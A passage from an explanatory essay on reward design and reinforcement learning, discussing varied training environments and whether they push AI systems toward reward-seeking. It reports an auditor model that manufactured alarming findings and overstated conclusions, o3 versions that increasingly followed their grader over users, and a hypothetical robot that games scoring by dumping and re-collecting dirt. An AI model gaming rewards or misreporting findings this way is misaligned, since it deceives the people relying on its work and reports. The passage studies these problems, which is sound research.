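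They advise starting with equal weights unless there is strong evidence for others. This is a reasonable default for getting training to work on these three scores, but a company cannot use it to decide whether a more readable diagram is worth a missing step in the process.

### Training on more environments

Many of these failures come from a narrow range of training or test situations, so an obvious remedy is to train on a wider range. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) gives an example where this helped. The paper describes training a language model to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. When the model was rewarded for concerning findings, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. It also learned to state conclusions it had not established when it was trained with a simple pass-or-fail reward on models that all had hidden bad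 behaviour.

A judge that compared two investigations of the same model worked better. Training also had to include models with nothing to hide, because without them the auditor raised too many false alarms. When these harmless cases made up half of the training, the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 on avoiding false alarms. It also coped with new models whose hidden behaviour came from training instead of instructions, and with different software for questioning them. The harmless cases helped because, without them, always suspecting the worst had looked as good as investigating carefully.

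*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the underlying process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait is associated with success. The researchers trained a small simulated policy with a reward that depended on the quality of each action. An unrelated trait spread during training when they made it more common among good actions, and declined when they made it more common among bad ones. The equation tracked these changes closely.

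A cleaning robot trained in a test flat where dirt collects along the walls could learn to stay close to walls, because doing so goes with high reward. Adding training homes where the dirt is in the middle of the room weakens that association. Varied training is therefore good at removing habits that earn reward only in certain places, but it leaves habits that earn reward everywhere.

One such habit could be seeking the reward itself, which means working out what will score well and doing that. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes this more likely, and that enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures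 make a trait more common. It does not settle whether the argument is right, but such measurements could help test arguments like it, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

A rough calculation shows how training in more environments could favor general strategies over narrow skills. Suppose the computing budget allows 1,000 practice runs, split evenly among the environments. With two environments, a skill that works in only one gets 500 runs of practice. With 100 environments it gets 10, while a strategy that works everywhere still gets all 1,000. Reward-seeking is a general strategy, but understanding the task and reasoning well are too, so varied training doesn't necessarily produce reward-seekers.

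The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions followed the grader more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so neither result directly tests whether more varied training encourages reward-seeking.

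If variety does encourage reward-seeking, adding environments can make an agent with hand-chosen weights less brittle without bringing it closer to what the designer wants. Extra environments are most useful if someone watches the agent in them and corrects the reward, as the designer does in He and Dragan's method. Suppose a developer instead trains the cleaning robot in a thousand simulated homes without correcting the reward, which is based on the weight of the dirt collected in some homes and on a floor inspection in others. A robot that simply cleans does well in all of them. A robot that has learned to find out which scoring method applies can do as well where the floor is inspected and better where the dirt is weighed, by tipping out its dust and collecting it again. Adding more homes with the same two scoring methods would only give it more practice at this.
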